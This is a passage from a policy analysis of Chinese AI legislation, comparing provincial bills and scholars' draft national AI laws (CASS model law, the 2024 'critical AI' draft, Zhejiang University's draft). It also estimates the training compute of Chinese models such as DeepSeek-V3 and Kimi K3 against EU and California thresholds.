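The 2022 regulations already graded risks. High-risk applications need a prior assessment and risk warnings, while medium-risk and low-risk ones need only disclosure in advance and control afterwards. The new bills keep this arrangement and specify that the grading standards should focus on the risk of the application. Dong Yulan, who heads the AI division of Hangzhou's development and reform commission, told 瞭望 that the level and type of supervision should depend on the specific scenario, the level of intelligence and a prior risk assessment, and be adjusted as the technology changes.

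Dong's first two criteria are the same as TC260's. Dong's list omits the frameworks' third factor, application scale, perhaps because officials expect the risk assessment to cover it. Dong also said the approach leaves room for more detailed lists of risks and supervisory standards. Hangzhou could therefore refer to TC260's grading standard once it is final, which would give a voluntary document some binding effect within the city.

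Many other provisions also depend on use. In Jiangsu's draft, a provider must explain an algorithm's decision in understandable terms on request, if the decision may affect personal or public interests in a key field such as health care, finance or justice. This duty could cover a lending tool, however small its model. Hangzhou's draft requires providers to assess whether their algorithms are fair and explainable. Jiangsu, Wuxi and Hangzhou would make providers of generative AI responsible for preventing illegal content and handling emergencies. Nanjing and Hangzhou would allow limited trials of new technology whose risks are still uncertain.

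Liaowang mentions no threshold for training compute in any of the bills. The bills treat computing power mainly as something to supply, for instance by coordinating data centres with electricity generation. The Guangdong and Hangzhou drafts contain clauses on a "token economy", in which tokens are the unit for measuring and allocating AI services. Token counts could measure the scale of an application and the compute used to run its model, which is about two operations per active parameter for each token. A service that processes a trillion tokens on a model with 32 billion active parameters performs roughly 6.4 × 10^22 operations. But these clauses are meant to promote a market, and Liaowang describes no safety duty that depends on token counts.

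These bills will become binding once a local people's congress or its standing committee adopts them, but only within that province or city. A local compute threshold would be easy to avoid, because a developer in Hangzhou could rent chips in another province and train its model there. A duty that applies to the use of AI in local hospitals or courts would be harder to avoid. The legislators and scholars whom Liaowang interviewed want national legislation to settle the larger questions, including liability for harm and supervision across regions.

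## Negative lists and critical AI in scholars' draft laws

Scholars have written several drafts of the national AI law that these local legislators are waiting for. The drafts have no legal force, but they show how Chinese specialists would choose which systems need the strictest supervision. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) proposed a list of AI that needs a permit. Zhang Linghan and six co-authors proposed a class of "critical AI" that includes foundation models above a certain level of compute and size. The newest draft, from Zhejiang University, compares what a system can do with the task it is given.

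### A list of AI that needs a permit

The CASS model law appeared in August 2023, the same month the Interim Measures took effect. Zhou Hui, who works on internet law at the academy, led the drafting group. Article 23 of the English text, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), provides for a "negative list" of AI products and services. Those on the list would need a permit, while all others would need only a filing. A new National AI Office would write the list and update it regularly.

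The office would consider how important the AI is to economic and social development. It would also consider how much someone could harm national security, the public interest, the economic order, or the rights of individuals and organisations by attacking, altering or destroying the AI, or by illegally obtaining or using it. These questions suit software that runs a power grid, but they are harder to answer for a general-purpose model that nobody uses yet. They also don't clearly cover a model that does damage without being attacked or illegally used.

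Article 23 sets no threshold for compute, size or benchmark performance, but the office could probably add one. If it listed foundation models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a developer would need a permit before training such a model, because Article 24 requires permits for research and development as well as for providing the product or service. Article 24 does not exempt universities or models that a company does not release. The EU's compute threshold is milder, since it imposes duties on providers but does not require a licence to train.

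Article 25 requires an applicant to be a legal entity established in mainland China with a Chinese citizen in charge. The applicant must also have specialist staff, systems for quality control and ethics review, an emergency procedure, and suitable premises and funding. The office has 10 working days for a preliminary review and must decide within 45 days of accepting the application, or 55 with an extension. That is slightly less than the average of two months it took to file a chatbot in Beijing in early 2026. But a company with a diagnostic system on the list, for example, would have to wait before starting development rather than before launch. It would have to apply again if better technology, a new use or a new group of users changed the risk.

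The application rules seem designed for finished products. Article 26 requires a security assessment report and summaries of technical logs, but a company that has not started development has nothing to assess and no logs. A company that operates without a permit could pay up to 4% of its previous year's revenue, but the penalty clause mistakenly cites Article 32, which deals with requests for clarification, instead of Article 24.

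Article 59 would also let the office add foreign organisations to the list if they harm China's security or its citizens' rights, and then restrict or ban their AI activities in China. A company could therefore be listed because of a political dispute, whatever its models can do.

### Foundation models without a definition

Article 43 adds duties for developers of foundation models, whether or not their models are on the list. They must manage security risks, keep proper control of the model and its data, and set fair rules for its use. They must help companies that build on the model to comply with the law, and stop serving those that seriously break it. They must also publish a social responsibility report every year and set up an independent body, mainly of outsiders, to supervise development.

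Article 71 defines AI and its developers, providers and users, but not foundation models, and Article 43 sets no minimum model size. A start-up with a billion-parameter model could therefore need the same independent supervisory body as the developer of China's largest model. A threshold would have protected small developers from this requirement.

The definition of a developer has the opposite problem. The Chinese text covers those who "only" (仅) carry out research and development. Read literally, this excludes a company that both trains a foundation model and runs a chatbot on it. That exclusion is almost certainly unintended.

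Several specialists commented on version 1.0 in the DigiChina forum by Webster and Zhou, *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*. Jason Zhou, of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, took "foundation model" to have its usual meaning, a model trained on large amounts of data and suited to many uses. He saw Article 43 as evidence that Chinese and foreign experts were beginning to share concerns about the most advanced models, but he found the draft unclear about which capabilities would put a system on the negative list.

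Mingli Shi similarly warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology. Shi also doubted that a new office could end the overlap between regulators unless the law gave it real powers of investigation and enforcement and limited those of existing agencies. Qiheng Chen welcomed the separate duties for foundation-model developers, whom the Interim Measures do not distinguish from other service providers. Chen mainly objected that the draft made no allowance for open-source models, whose developers may be researchers unable to afford continuing compliance.

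Article 73 partly addresses the complaint about vagueness, because the office would have to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect. Companies would know which products initially needed a permit, but they couldn't predict later additions, which matters for a project that takes years to develop.

### Version 2.0 and a user threshold

CASS had published version 2.0 by May 2024, when Zhou Hui explained it in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a symposium in a Beihang University journal. Companies would still need a permit to develop or provide AI on the negative list. The main change is that providers of AI outside the list would have to file only if their service had reached a certain number of users, whereas version 1.0 required all of them to file within 10 working days of launch. Organisations that only carry out research and development would not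 have to file either.

Zhou's explanation gives no user figure. CASS introduced a threshold based on reach, not compute, and used it only for the lighter of the two procedures. The provider of a new chatbot that has 5,000 users and is outside the negative list would have to file under version 1.0 but not under version 2.0. Under the current binding rules, the provider must file before launch if the chatbot meets the public-influence trigger.

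Zhou defended the negative list as a way to give companies certainty. He argued that AI changes quickly and that unclear criteria for grading risk would disrupt companies' plans and raise their costs. Looking up a product on a list is easier than working out which of five risk levels it belongs to. But officials must still decide what to put on the list, and the criteria in Article 23 of version 1.0 are about as vague as a risk grade.

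Version 2.0 also partly addressed Chen's objection. Zhou said that people who provide AI free and as open source could, under certain conditions, face reduced liability or none. Other proposals include tax credits for spending on safety, lighter personal information duties when developing foundation models, and special zones where cities could set their own AI rules more freely. Zhou wanted specific provisions for high-risk AI and for developing foundation models, but mentioned no compute or parameter threshold for either.

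### Critical AI in the 2024 draft

The draft by Zhang Linghan and six co-authors does mention compute as a criterion. They published it on 16 March 2024, and an English translation followed in May, Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). Article 50 lists four types of critical AI:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity
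- any foundation model that reaches "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use"
- other cases that laws or State Council regulations specify.

The entry on foundation models combines compute and parameters with a measure of reach, but gives no number for any of them. Other articles in the translation use "compute" for data centres, but here the word describes a model and appears next to its parameters, so it most likely means training compute.

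The wording leaves open how officials should combine the three measures. Suppose they set the levels at 10^25 FLOP, 100 billion parameters and 10 million monthly users, figures invented for this example. The trillion-parameter model described earlier, which took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would reach the parameter and user levels but not the compute level if it had 50 million users. The 120-billion-parameter model, which took 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, would reach the compute and parameter levels but not the user level if it had 200,000 users. Neither model would be critical if all three levels are required, as the English "and" suggests, but both would be if one is enough.

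In the symposium, Zhang summarised this entry as foundation models that reach "a certain level of capability" (达到一定能力级别). She seems to have regarded compute and parameters as signs of what a model can do, as the EU does in its presumption about models above 10^25 FLOP. Scale of use instead indicates how many people a failure could affect, and even a weak model can have many users. If the drafters wanted to cover both powerful models and widely used ones, treating the measures as alternatives would make more sense.

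### Who decides, and what follows

Under Article 61, the government departments that oversee AI would set the grading standards and adjust them as technology, industries and uses change. A national coordination body would work with them on rules for critical AI. Article 62 would have the state identify critical AI and announce the results. A provider would have to register within seven working days of receiving an official notice that its AI was critical.

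A model would therefore become critical when officials identified it, not when its developer passed a fixed number of operations. The developer would not have to judge its own model's status. But the draft does not require developers to report how much compute they have used, so officials might have to rely on inspections or published estimates. In the EU, by contrast, the provider itself must notify the Commission.

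A model could also be identified as critical AI too late. Article 51 requires developers to plan and build security measures together with the critical AI, so they need to know during development that the model will qualify. They could judge this from its compute and parameters, but not from its scale of use.

The extra duties resemble those that governments often impose on operators of important infrastructure:

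| | Other AI | Critical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before launch and after significant changes | Also at least once a year |
| Registration | Only where another rule requires it | Within seven working days of the official notice |
| Staff | No dedicated security unit | A dedicated security unit and a named person in charge |
| Emergencies | Deal with incidents at once and report major ones | Also prepare an emergency plan |
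| Official supervision | General powers of inspection | Also regular assessments, random tests and emergency drills |
| Damage to others | Provider is liable if it failed in its duties | Provider is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault |

Article 49 of the draft leaves licensing to other laws and State Council regulations, so the draft itself does not require a permit to train or release critical AI. For many companies, the liability rule could matter more than registration. If a critical medical system injured a patient, the provider would have to show that it had acted properly. Version 1.0 of the CASS model law put this burden on developers and providers of every kind of AI.

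This difference supports Wang and colleagues' description of the CASS model law as centralised and precautionary, and of the 2024 scholars' draft as a more flexible, tiered system. The contrast is weaker for CASS version 2.0, which exempts small services from filing. The 2024 scholars' draft still allows companies to be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations.

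A risk assessment for critical AI must cover discrimination, effects on the public interest and individual rights, ethics review, and whether the safeguards match the risk. The draft's duties for critical AI do not specifically include testing for dangerous capabilities. A thorough assessor might still test whether a foundation model could help someone make a weapon, but the draft doesn't say how to do this or what result would be unacceptable.

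### General-purpose AI and the exemptions

Article 77 comes closer to requiring such tests. It applies to general-purpose AI, which Article 94 defines as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can apply in multiple fields. Developers must make it safe using technical methods including value alignment, which roughly means training it to act in accordance with human values. They must also make it more transparent, regularly assess its safety in light of its risks and capabilities, and report the results to the authorities.

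The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with human-like abilities across many fields. The translators preferred "general AI" because the definition does not require the system to think like a human. On this reading, the article could already apply to an ordinary chatbot that writes, translates and programs. A regulator who read the term as artificial general intelligence could limit the article to far more advanced systems.

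Neither Article 77 nor the definition mentions compute or size. A small but versatile model could fall under Article 77 without being critical AI, while a large and popular one could fall under both. In the EU, providers must evaluate a general-purpose model for systemic risk only if it is classified as posing such risk, usually because of its compute. The 2024 scholars' draft would require regular safety assessments of general-purpose AI at any scale, but reserve most of the organisational duties for critical AI.

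Article 95 leaves a large gap in both sets of rules by excluding free and open-source AI from the whole law. A company could train a model with trillions of parameters, release it free of charge and owe none of these duties for the release. The exclusion probably wouldn't cover the company's paid services using the same model. In the EU, the extra duties still apply to open-source models above the threshold.

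Han Xuzhi, a co-author, defended the exclusion in the symposium, arguing that open-source developers cannot effectively control what others do with their models and that extra duties would damage an important part of the industry. The first point is a good reason not to hold developers responsible for every later misuse, but it doesn't justify excusing them from testing a model before release, while they still have full control of it.

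The draft also excludes scientific research. Han was concerned that university laboratories would otherwise have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality rules. He explained that the law should cover development when the resulting product or service will go to other people, but not research that produces no product or service. A company that trained a very powerful model only for its own scientists might therefore argue that it was exempt, as it could under the Interim Measures.

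### Why the drafters wanted an upper class

The co-authors presented critical AI mainly as a way to regulate everyone else more lightly. Zhang said that heavier duties for a limited class would let the law reduce the burden on ordinary developers and providers. Cheng Ying, who works at a research institute under the industry ministry, described China's AI industry as leading the countries that were still catching up. In Cheng's view, strict rules for all AI would slow the industry further.

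In support, Cheng cited the EU's AI Act, which placed most of its duties on high-risk AI and gave special attention to general-purpose models with systemic risk. She also described Biden's executive order as requiring disclosure only for models more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The order's main test was 10^26 operations, so Cheng, like Zhang, treated compute as a proxy for capability. She wanted a Chinese law to define its classes by use, technical capability and number of users.

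A threshold meant mainly to spare ordinary companies would probably be high. Under Article 61, grading standards are to be adjusted as technology develops, so officials could raise the threshold as more companies reached it.

Yang Jianjun, another co-author, put more weight on safety. He argued that the law should set stricter requirements for developing critical AI, including assessment, risk disclosure and emergency response. His examples of danger were mostly attacks, accidents, invasions of privacy and discriminatory uses of AI, rather than models that escape human control. The critical AI category covers these dangers reasonably well through its entries on infrastructure and personal rights, without measuring compute.

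### Matching ability to the task

The most recent proposal rejects the idea that a more powerful system is necessarily more dangerous. In early October 2026, Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) reported on version 1.0 of Zhejiang University's draft, which has 99 articles in eight chapters. The team worked on it for almost half a year and cut it from 174 articles. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital law, told the outlet that risk comes from a mismatch between three things, not from how powerful a machine is.

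Sun's three criteria are ability (能), intelligence (智) and task (事). Ability is what a system can carry out, and its level depends on the system's autonomy, the tools it may use, how long it can run without interruption and how far it can change the digital or physical world. Intelligence means cognitive maturity, which includes accuracy, recognising unusual inputs, correcting errors and giving explanations, as well as arrangements for human control. Sun grades the task by how many people it affects, how severely, and whether they could reverse the damage.

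| Dimension | Levels |
|---|---|
| Ability | Assisted processing, limited automation, high automation, autonomous execution |
| Cognitive maturity | Basic, general, fairly high, highly controlled |
| Effect of the task | Low, general, high |

These levels allow 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations. In one of Sun's examples, a system can operate continuously but cannot reliably recognise abnormal situations, and its task directly affects people's physical safety. This combination is a mismatch, even if each part would be acceptable in another setting. The company could improve the system, restrict what it may do or give it a simpler task. Sun prefers moving a weak system to easier work over scrapping it.

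The draft presumes that a task has a high effect if it could significantly affect large numbers of people or if it involves, for example, health, personal freedom, education, employment, justice, public safety or major property. Some applications would be illegal whatever their level. Companies would assess a particular version of a system for a particular use and environment, and repeat the assessment when any of these changed.

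Capability is therefore part of the trigger, but the published accounts of the draft mention no threshold for training compute or parameters. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP that only suggests answers to a librarian might count as assisted processing. The same model, with its compute and parameters unchanged, would reach a higher level of ability if the library let it order books and pay suppliers by itself.

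Sun explains the theory behind the draft in *中国人工智能立法：从防风险到求适配* (2026), an essay for a Hong Kong journal. He argues that current systems are often better at acting than at understanding, and that people mistake fluent answers for sound judgment. He considers strong ability combined with weak understanding the most dangerous mismatch, because the system turns bad judgments into actions. An example would be an agent that can move money but cannot tell a real invoice from a forged one.

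This argument is less convincing for deliberate misuse. A system that understands biology well, corrects its own mistakes and explains each step would do well on several measures of cognitive maturity. The same qualities would make it more useful to someone trying to create a pathogen. The draft's levels of ability and task might still identify the danger, but only if the assessor considers what a malicious user could ask for as well as the company's intended use.

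Measuring maturity is also difficult. Sun accepts that nobody can directly verify whether a machine understands anything, so regulators have to judge it by its performance. He suggests testing reasoning, explanation, the transfer of knowledge to new problems and self-correction. But a system that performs well may score highly for both ability and maturity, which makes it harder to find a gap between them. The draft's measures of maturity also include cybersecurity, traceability and arrangements for human takeover. A company could improve some of these without making the model more intelligent.

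Sun told Red Star News that the team still needed to work out how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how to connect assessment results to the existing rules on compensation for harm. Until the team settles the test and the size of the gap, two assessors could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same medical system.

Sun also criticises the EU's AI Act for classifying AI by field of use and consequences for fundamental rights, without making the structure of AI's capabilities a primary criterion. The criticism fits the act's list of high-risk uses, but his essay does not discuss the act's separate class of general-purpose models with systemic risk, for which capability is the legal criterion. That class is one answer to his complaint that classifying by field misses risks that cross several fields.

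His warning against "risk anxiety" is only partly right. Sun observes that several risks are much less likely to occur together than any one of them is to occur alone, so regulators should not assume that they will all arrive at once. Suppose there are five independent risks, each with a probability of 10%. The probability that all five occur is

0.1^5 = 0.00001, or 0.001%

The probability that at least one occurs is

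1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41, or 41%

A law that assumed all five would happen would be too strict, but legislators still have good reason to prepare for each of them.

Scholars told Caixin that the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. A user or compute threshold can exempt most small firms with little paperwork. Sun's approach could more precisely exempt small firms' harmless products, but someone would first have to assess each product on three dimensions.

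### The drafts compared

The Zhejiang team plans further versions, so the last row of the table below may change.

| Draft | Trigger | Number | Stage at which it applies | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASS 1.0, August 2023 | Place on the negative list | None | Before development and before provision | Permit |
| CASS 1.0 | Any foundation model | None | Development | Risk management, outside supervision and an annual report |
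| CASS 2.0, by May 2024 | User numbers, for services outside the list | A threshold, figure not given in the drafter's account | After the service reaches the threshold | Filing |
| 2024 scholars' draft | Critical AI, including foundation models at a certain level of compute, parameters and use | None | Development and provision, with registration after an official notice | Annual assessment, registration and stricter liability |
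| 2024 scholars' draft | General-purpose AI with broad capabilities | None | Development | Value alignment and regular safety assessments |
| Zhejiang 1.0, October 2026 | Match between ability, cognitive maturity and task | Levels for each, but no compute or parameter figure reported | From research to withdrawal | Assessment of fit and controls that match the result |

### Computing power as something to supply

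The 2024 scholars' draft mentions compute only once as a reason to supervise a model, but has two articles on increasing its supply. Article 15 requires the state to build more computing infrastructure and develop standards for it. Article 16 adds public computing platforms, a market for computing resources and affordable access for small and medium-sized firms. The general principles also provide for better allocation of computing power and require governments to consider the environment when they build it.

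Article 16 gives provincial or higher authorities one strong power over computing facilities. They may appoint another operator to take over a facility that faces significant risks or whose operator can no longer run it. The stated purpose is to keep the facility running, and the draft does not provide for using this power to stop a dangerous training run.

Like the 2024 scholars' draft, Version 1.0 of the CASS model law would have the state help developers obtain more compute, without setting a general limit on how much they could use. Article 10 encourages organisations to share computing power. Article 16 calls for national data centres, public computing platforms and trade in computing resources. It also encourages universities and companies to build their own facilities.

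Zheng Zhifeng, a co-author of the 2024 scholars' draft, noted in the symposium that both drafts organise their chapters on supporting AI largely around algorithms, computing power and data. Zhao Jingwu, who also co-wrote the 2024 draft, and Zhou Ruijue argued that government should help supply these resources where the market fails to do so, for example, when a company with an early lead prevents later competitors from getting them.

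A state can supply compute and also use it as a trigger for extra legal duties, but the two aims could conflict. If public platforms helped small companies train larger models, some of those companies might cross a compute threshold because of the government's support. Officials would then have to raise the threshold, exempt the companies or accept that the support brought extra duties.

### Influence on official drafting

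Scholars' drafts sometimes help shape Chinese laws, but they can also be forgotten. Webster and Zhou give the example of personal information law in their introduction to the forum. A government office asked a team that included the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua to work on a law, and the team completed a draft in 2005. The official project then stalled for years. By the time it resumed, technology and law had changed so much that little of the draft is visible in the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021.

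The same could happen to the CASS model law. Version 1.0 was meant as a reference for legislators, but it is now more than three years old and predates reasoning models and most of today's agents. There is no official bill to compare it with. The AI article added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 supports computing power, as the drafts do, but this is weak evidence that they influenced it, because the scholars were following government policy. Version 1.0 even requires the state to carry out its existing development plan for AI.

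Six months after the 2024 scholars' draft, TC260 also proposed a threshold for powerful models. Its Framework 1.0 called for registering systems with a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity. The committee may have taken the idea from the scholars, from foreign law or from neither. Its later frameworks grade risk by other factors, so any influence the scholars had on the proposal has had little lasting effect.

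The Zhejiang draft has a clearer connection to lawmaking, at least locally. According to Red Star News, the team worked on it alongside research for two draft Hangzhou regulations, one of them on the AI industry. It also visited more than 20 companies and exchanged views with national ministries. Sun classifies AI partly by application scenario, level of intelligence and application scale, the three factors TC260 has used since 2025. Hangzhou officials also favour grading by scenario and level of intelligence. The scholars may have influenced the officials, or adopted criteria the officials already preferred.

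## Which models and services each criterion would catch

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot built on it needs a filing number. China's generative AI rules don't cover a much larger model that only its developer's staff use, but California's law can. Comparing the criteria on real models requires compute figures, most of which outsiders have to estimate.

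### Compute used by well-known Chinese models

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains both numbers that the usual formula needs. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The hardware figures support this estimate. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, so if the estimate is right, each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second. That is about a third of its peak at standard precision, which is plausible. The EU's count would also include the compute DeepSeek used to generate any non-public training text. But a model of this size would have to generate about 90 trillion tokens, six times what DeepSeek-V3 trained on, to bring the total to 10^25.

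Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, is harder to classify. It was then the world's largest open-source model by parameter count, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, but NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, lists the size of its training data as undisclosed.

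The formula still indicates that Kimi K3's training compute is very probably above 10^25 FLOP and almost certainly below 10^26. The model would reach 10^25 after 16 trillion tokens, and *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion for the previous model, Kimi K2. Even if Moonshot reused only those 15.5 trillion tokens, pretraining would take 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and a modest amount of synthetic data or reinforcement learning would bring the total counted under EU rules above the 10^25 threshold. With 36 trillion tokens, the amount used to train one of the European Commission's reference models, pretraining would take 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 would require about 160 trillion tokens.

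| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute | Tokens needed for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 45 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 52 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Not known | Not known | 34 trillion |
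| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Undisclosed | Probably 1 to 2.2 × 10^25 | 16 trillion |

A threshold of one trillion parameters would include Kimi K2 and exclude DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek-V3 took slightly more compute to train. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, is the source for DeepSeek V4 Pro's parameter counts.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is training an even larger model. 凤凰网's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, describes a model of up to 10 trillion parameters, though its final size was not yet settled. The model was in pretraining in August, a stage that usually takes three to six months. The report doesn't give the number of active parameters. If the active share is between DeepSeek V4 Pro's 3% and DeepSeek-V3's 5.5%, a 10-trillion-parameter model would reach 10^26 FLOP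 after roughly 30 to 54 trillion tokens. It could be the first Chinese model above the American threshold or finish just below it.

### How many Chinese models exceed 10^25 and 10^26

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, searched recent releases, benchmark rankings and popular downloads for models above the EU threshold. Its list, which runs to about mid-2025, contains 33 models worldwide. Four are Chinese:

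| Model | Developer | Estimated FLOP | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu | 1.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |

None of the four comes near 10^26. Only two models on the list have estimates above that level: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a more speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

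The count of four is uncertain. GLM-4 and Pangu Ultra are so close to the threshold that a 20% error could put either below it. Epoch AI estimated GLM-4-Plus's compute from its benchmark scores, using curves fitted to the scores of models with known compute. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The method's errors on Chinese models were all overestimates. It gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually took 7.9 × 10^24, and its figure for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. These developers got more performance out of each operation than the curves predicted. If the estimate for GLM-4-Plus were too high by the same factor as DeepSeek-V2's, the model's actual compute would be about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Doubao-pro would be the only one of the four clearly above the threshold.

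The true number could also be higher than four. Epoch AI lists 22 other models, including the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance, that it believes are below 10^25 but that could be above it. In a separate study of Chinese training runs, Epoch AI says it may cover Chinese models less well than others.

That study, which uses data up to January 2025, found that the compute used to train leading Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold elsewhere. At the Chinese rate, a tenfold increase takes about 26 months. Chinese developers were passing 10^25 in 2024, so a first training run above 10^26 in 2026 would fit the trend, although no published estimate yet puts a Chinese model above that level.

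A Chinese threshold of 10^25 FLOP would thus have covered about four models from three companies by mid-2025. China had more than 5,300 active AI companies that year, according to China Briefing. The threshold would have missed DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. In 2026 it would very probably cover Kimi K3, and perhaps Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters according to 华尔街见闻's *“大力出奇迹”！报道：字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，争取领先位置*.

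A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered no Chinese model on Epoch's list. On its own, it would have imposed no compliance costs on companies, and regulators would have learned nothing from it. If it had also required notice of planned training runs, ByteDance might have had to report its new model this year.

### Six cases

The cases below include DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3, each with a public chatbot in China, and four invented systems:

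- A company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and only its own staff use it, for programming and research.
- A companion chatbot has two million registered users. Its model has 3 billion parameters and trained on 5 trillion tokens, which took 9 × 10^22 FLOP.
- A laboratory publishes the parameters of a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Anyone may download them free of charge, but the laboratory runs no service.
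- A power company uses a model with 300 million parameters to predict demand and switch equipment on and off.

The results assume that each developer is subject to the law in question. "Number unset" means the answer depends on a figure nobody has set, and "discretion" means it depends on an official's judgment. The texts in the last two columns have no legal force.

| Case | EU, 10^25 FLOP | California, 10^26 FLOP | Public-influence trigger | User-count rules | Draft grading standard | Critical AI (2024 scholars' draft) |
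|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with chatbot | No, but the Commission could designate it (discretion) | No | Yes | Not a companion; large-platform status possible (discretion) | Depends on each application | Number unset; free open-source release excluded |
| Kimi K3 with chatbot | Very probably | Almost certainly not | Yes | Same as DeepSeek-V3 | Depends on each application | Number unset; free open-source release excluded |
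| Internal model | Uncertain | Yes | No | No | Depends on each application | Number unset; research may be excluded |
| Companion chatbot | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but level uncertain | Number unset; discretion over effect on personal rights |
| Open weights only | Yes | No | Probably not | No | Not until someone builds an application | No |
| Power-grid model | No | No | No | No | Yes, probably at a high level | Yes, once officials identify it |

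Each of the six criteria gives a different set of results. The EU and California thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so they classify Kimi K3 and the open weights differently. Neither covers the companion chatbot, which is the only case that China's user threshold for AI companions clearly covers.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3

In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the leading closed models. Epoch AI estimates that those two took 3.8 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, roughly 11 times the figure for DeepSeek-V3. Epoch inferred both estimates from benchmark scores, which makes the comparison a little circular, but a typical error in such estimates would still leave a wide gap.

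In December 2024, DeepSeek's model may well have met the EU's legal criterion, capabilities matching those of the most advanced models, without triggering its numerical presumption. The Commission could still designate such a model. The reported cost of DeepSeek's final training run, $5.6 million excluding earlier research, shows how cheaply a developer can train a strong model that stays below both thresholds.

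Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* announcement reports that scaling efficiency improved about 2.5 times over Kimi K2 in roughly a year. That is almost exactly the pace implied by the estimate that algorithmic progress doubles effective compute every nine months. If the figure is right, every 10^25 FLOP used to train Kimi K3 achieved as much as 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would have with the older design.

Moonshot could ask the European Commission to set aside the presumption for Kimi K3, but its own marketing would make this awkward. The Beijing government's announcement describes the model's overall intelligence as close to that of the leading closed models, and the EU's definition of systemic risk refers to roughly that level of capability.

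In China, both chatbots need a filing, regardless of their models' compute. The 2024 scholars' draft includes compute and parameter count in its criteria for critical AI, a class meant partly for large foundation models. But Kimi K3, the largest model any Chinese company had released by August 2026, would fall outside that class if its licence qualifies for the draft's open-source exclusion. Moonshot's paid services might still count as critical AI, depending on where officials set the thresholds.

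### The model that nobody outside can use

California's law clearly covers the internal model, and a developer above the revenue threshold must also report on the risks of using it internally.

The EU result is less certain. The AI Act mostly regulates models that a company places on the market. Under one recital, ordinary general-purpose models used purely for a company's own processes are exempt, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties by themselves, so a company that never offers the model to anyone in the EU could argue that the act does not apply.

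The Interim Measures exempt the same model in China, however capable it is. If the company then uses it to write training text for a small chatbot and offers the chatbot to the public, the company must file the chatbot. Reviewers will test the chatbot's answers, not the larger model's. An inspector who asked about the training data could learn that the larger model exists, but this would not bring the larger model under the filing rules.

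The draft grading standard could cover the internal model indirectly, through the tools that staff build with it. An agent that rewrites the company's own software would count as an application, and the company would grade it. The model itself would receive no grade, and two agents built on it could receive different ones.

### Companions, downloads and the power grid

The companion chatbot is well above the user threshold, but its provider would have needed an assessment at launch regardless of user numbers. The provider must also file the service. China Briefing reports that intermediaries quote 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for help with a generative AI filing, which most companies with two million users can afford.

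It is doubtful that the app would count as critical AI. Its two million users are less than 0.2% of China's internet users, and a usage threshold meant for the most important foundation models would probably be higher. Officials could instead use the draft's separate entry for AI with a significant impact on personal rights. That would be reasonable for an app that lonely people depend on, but the draft has no test for how serious the impact must be.

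If the same app instead called a version of Kimi K3 already filed in China, Moonshot would bear the EU's systemic-risk duties, while the app's provider would need only to register locally in China rather than make a filing.

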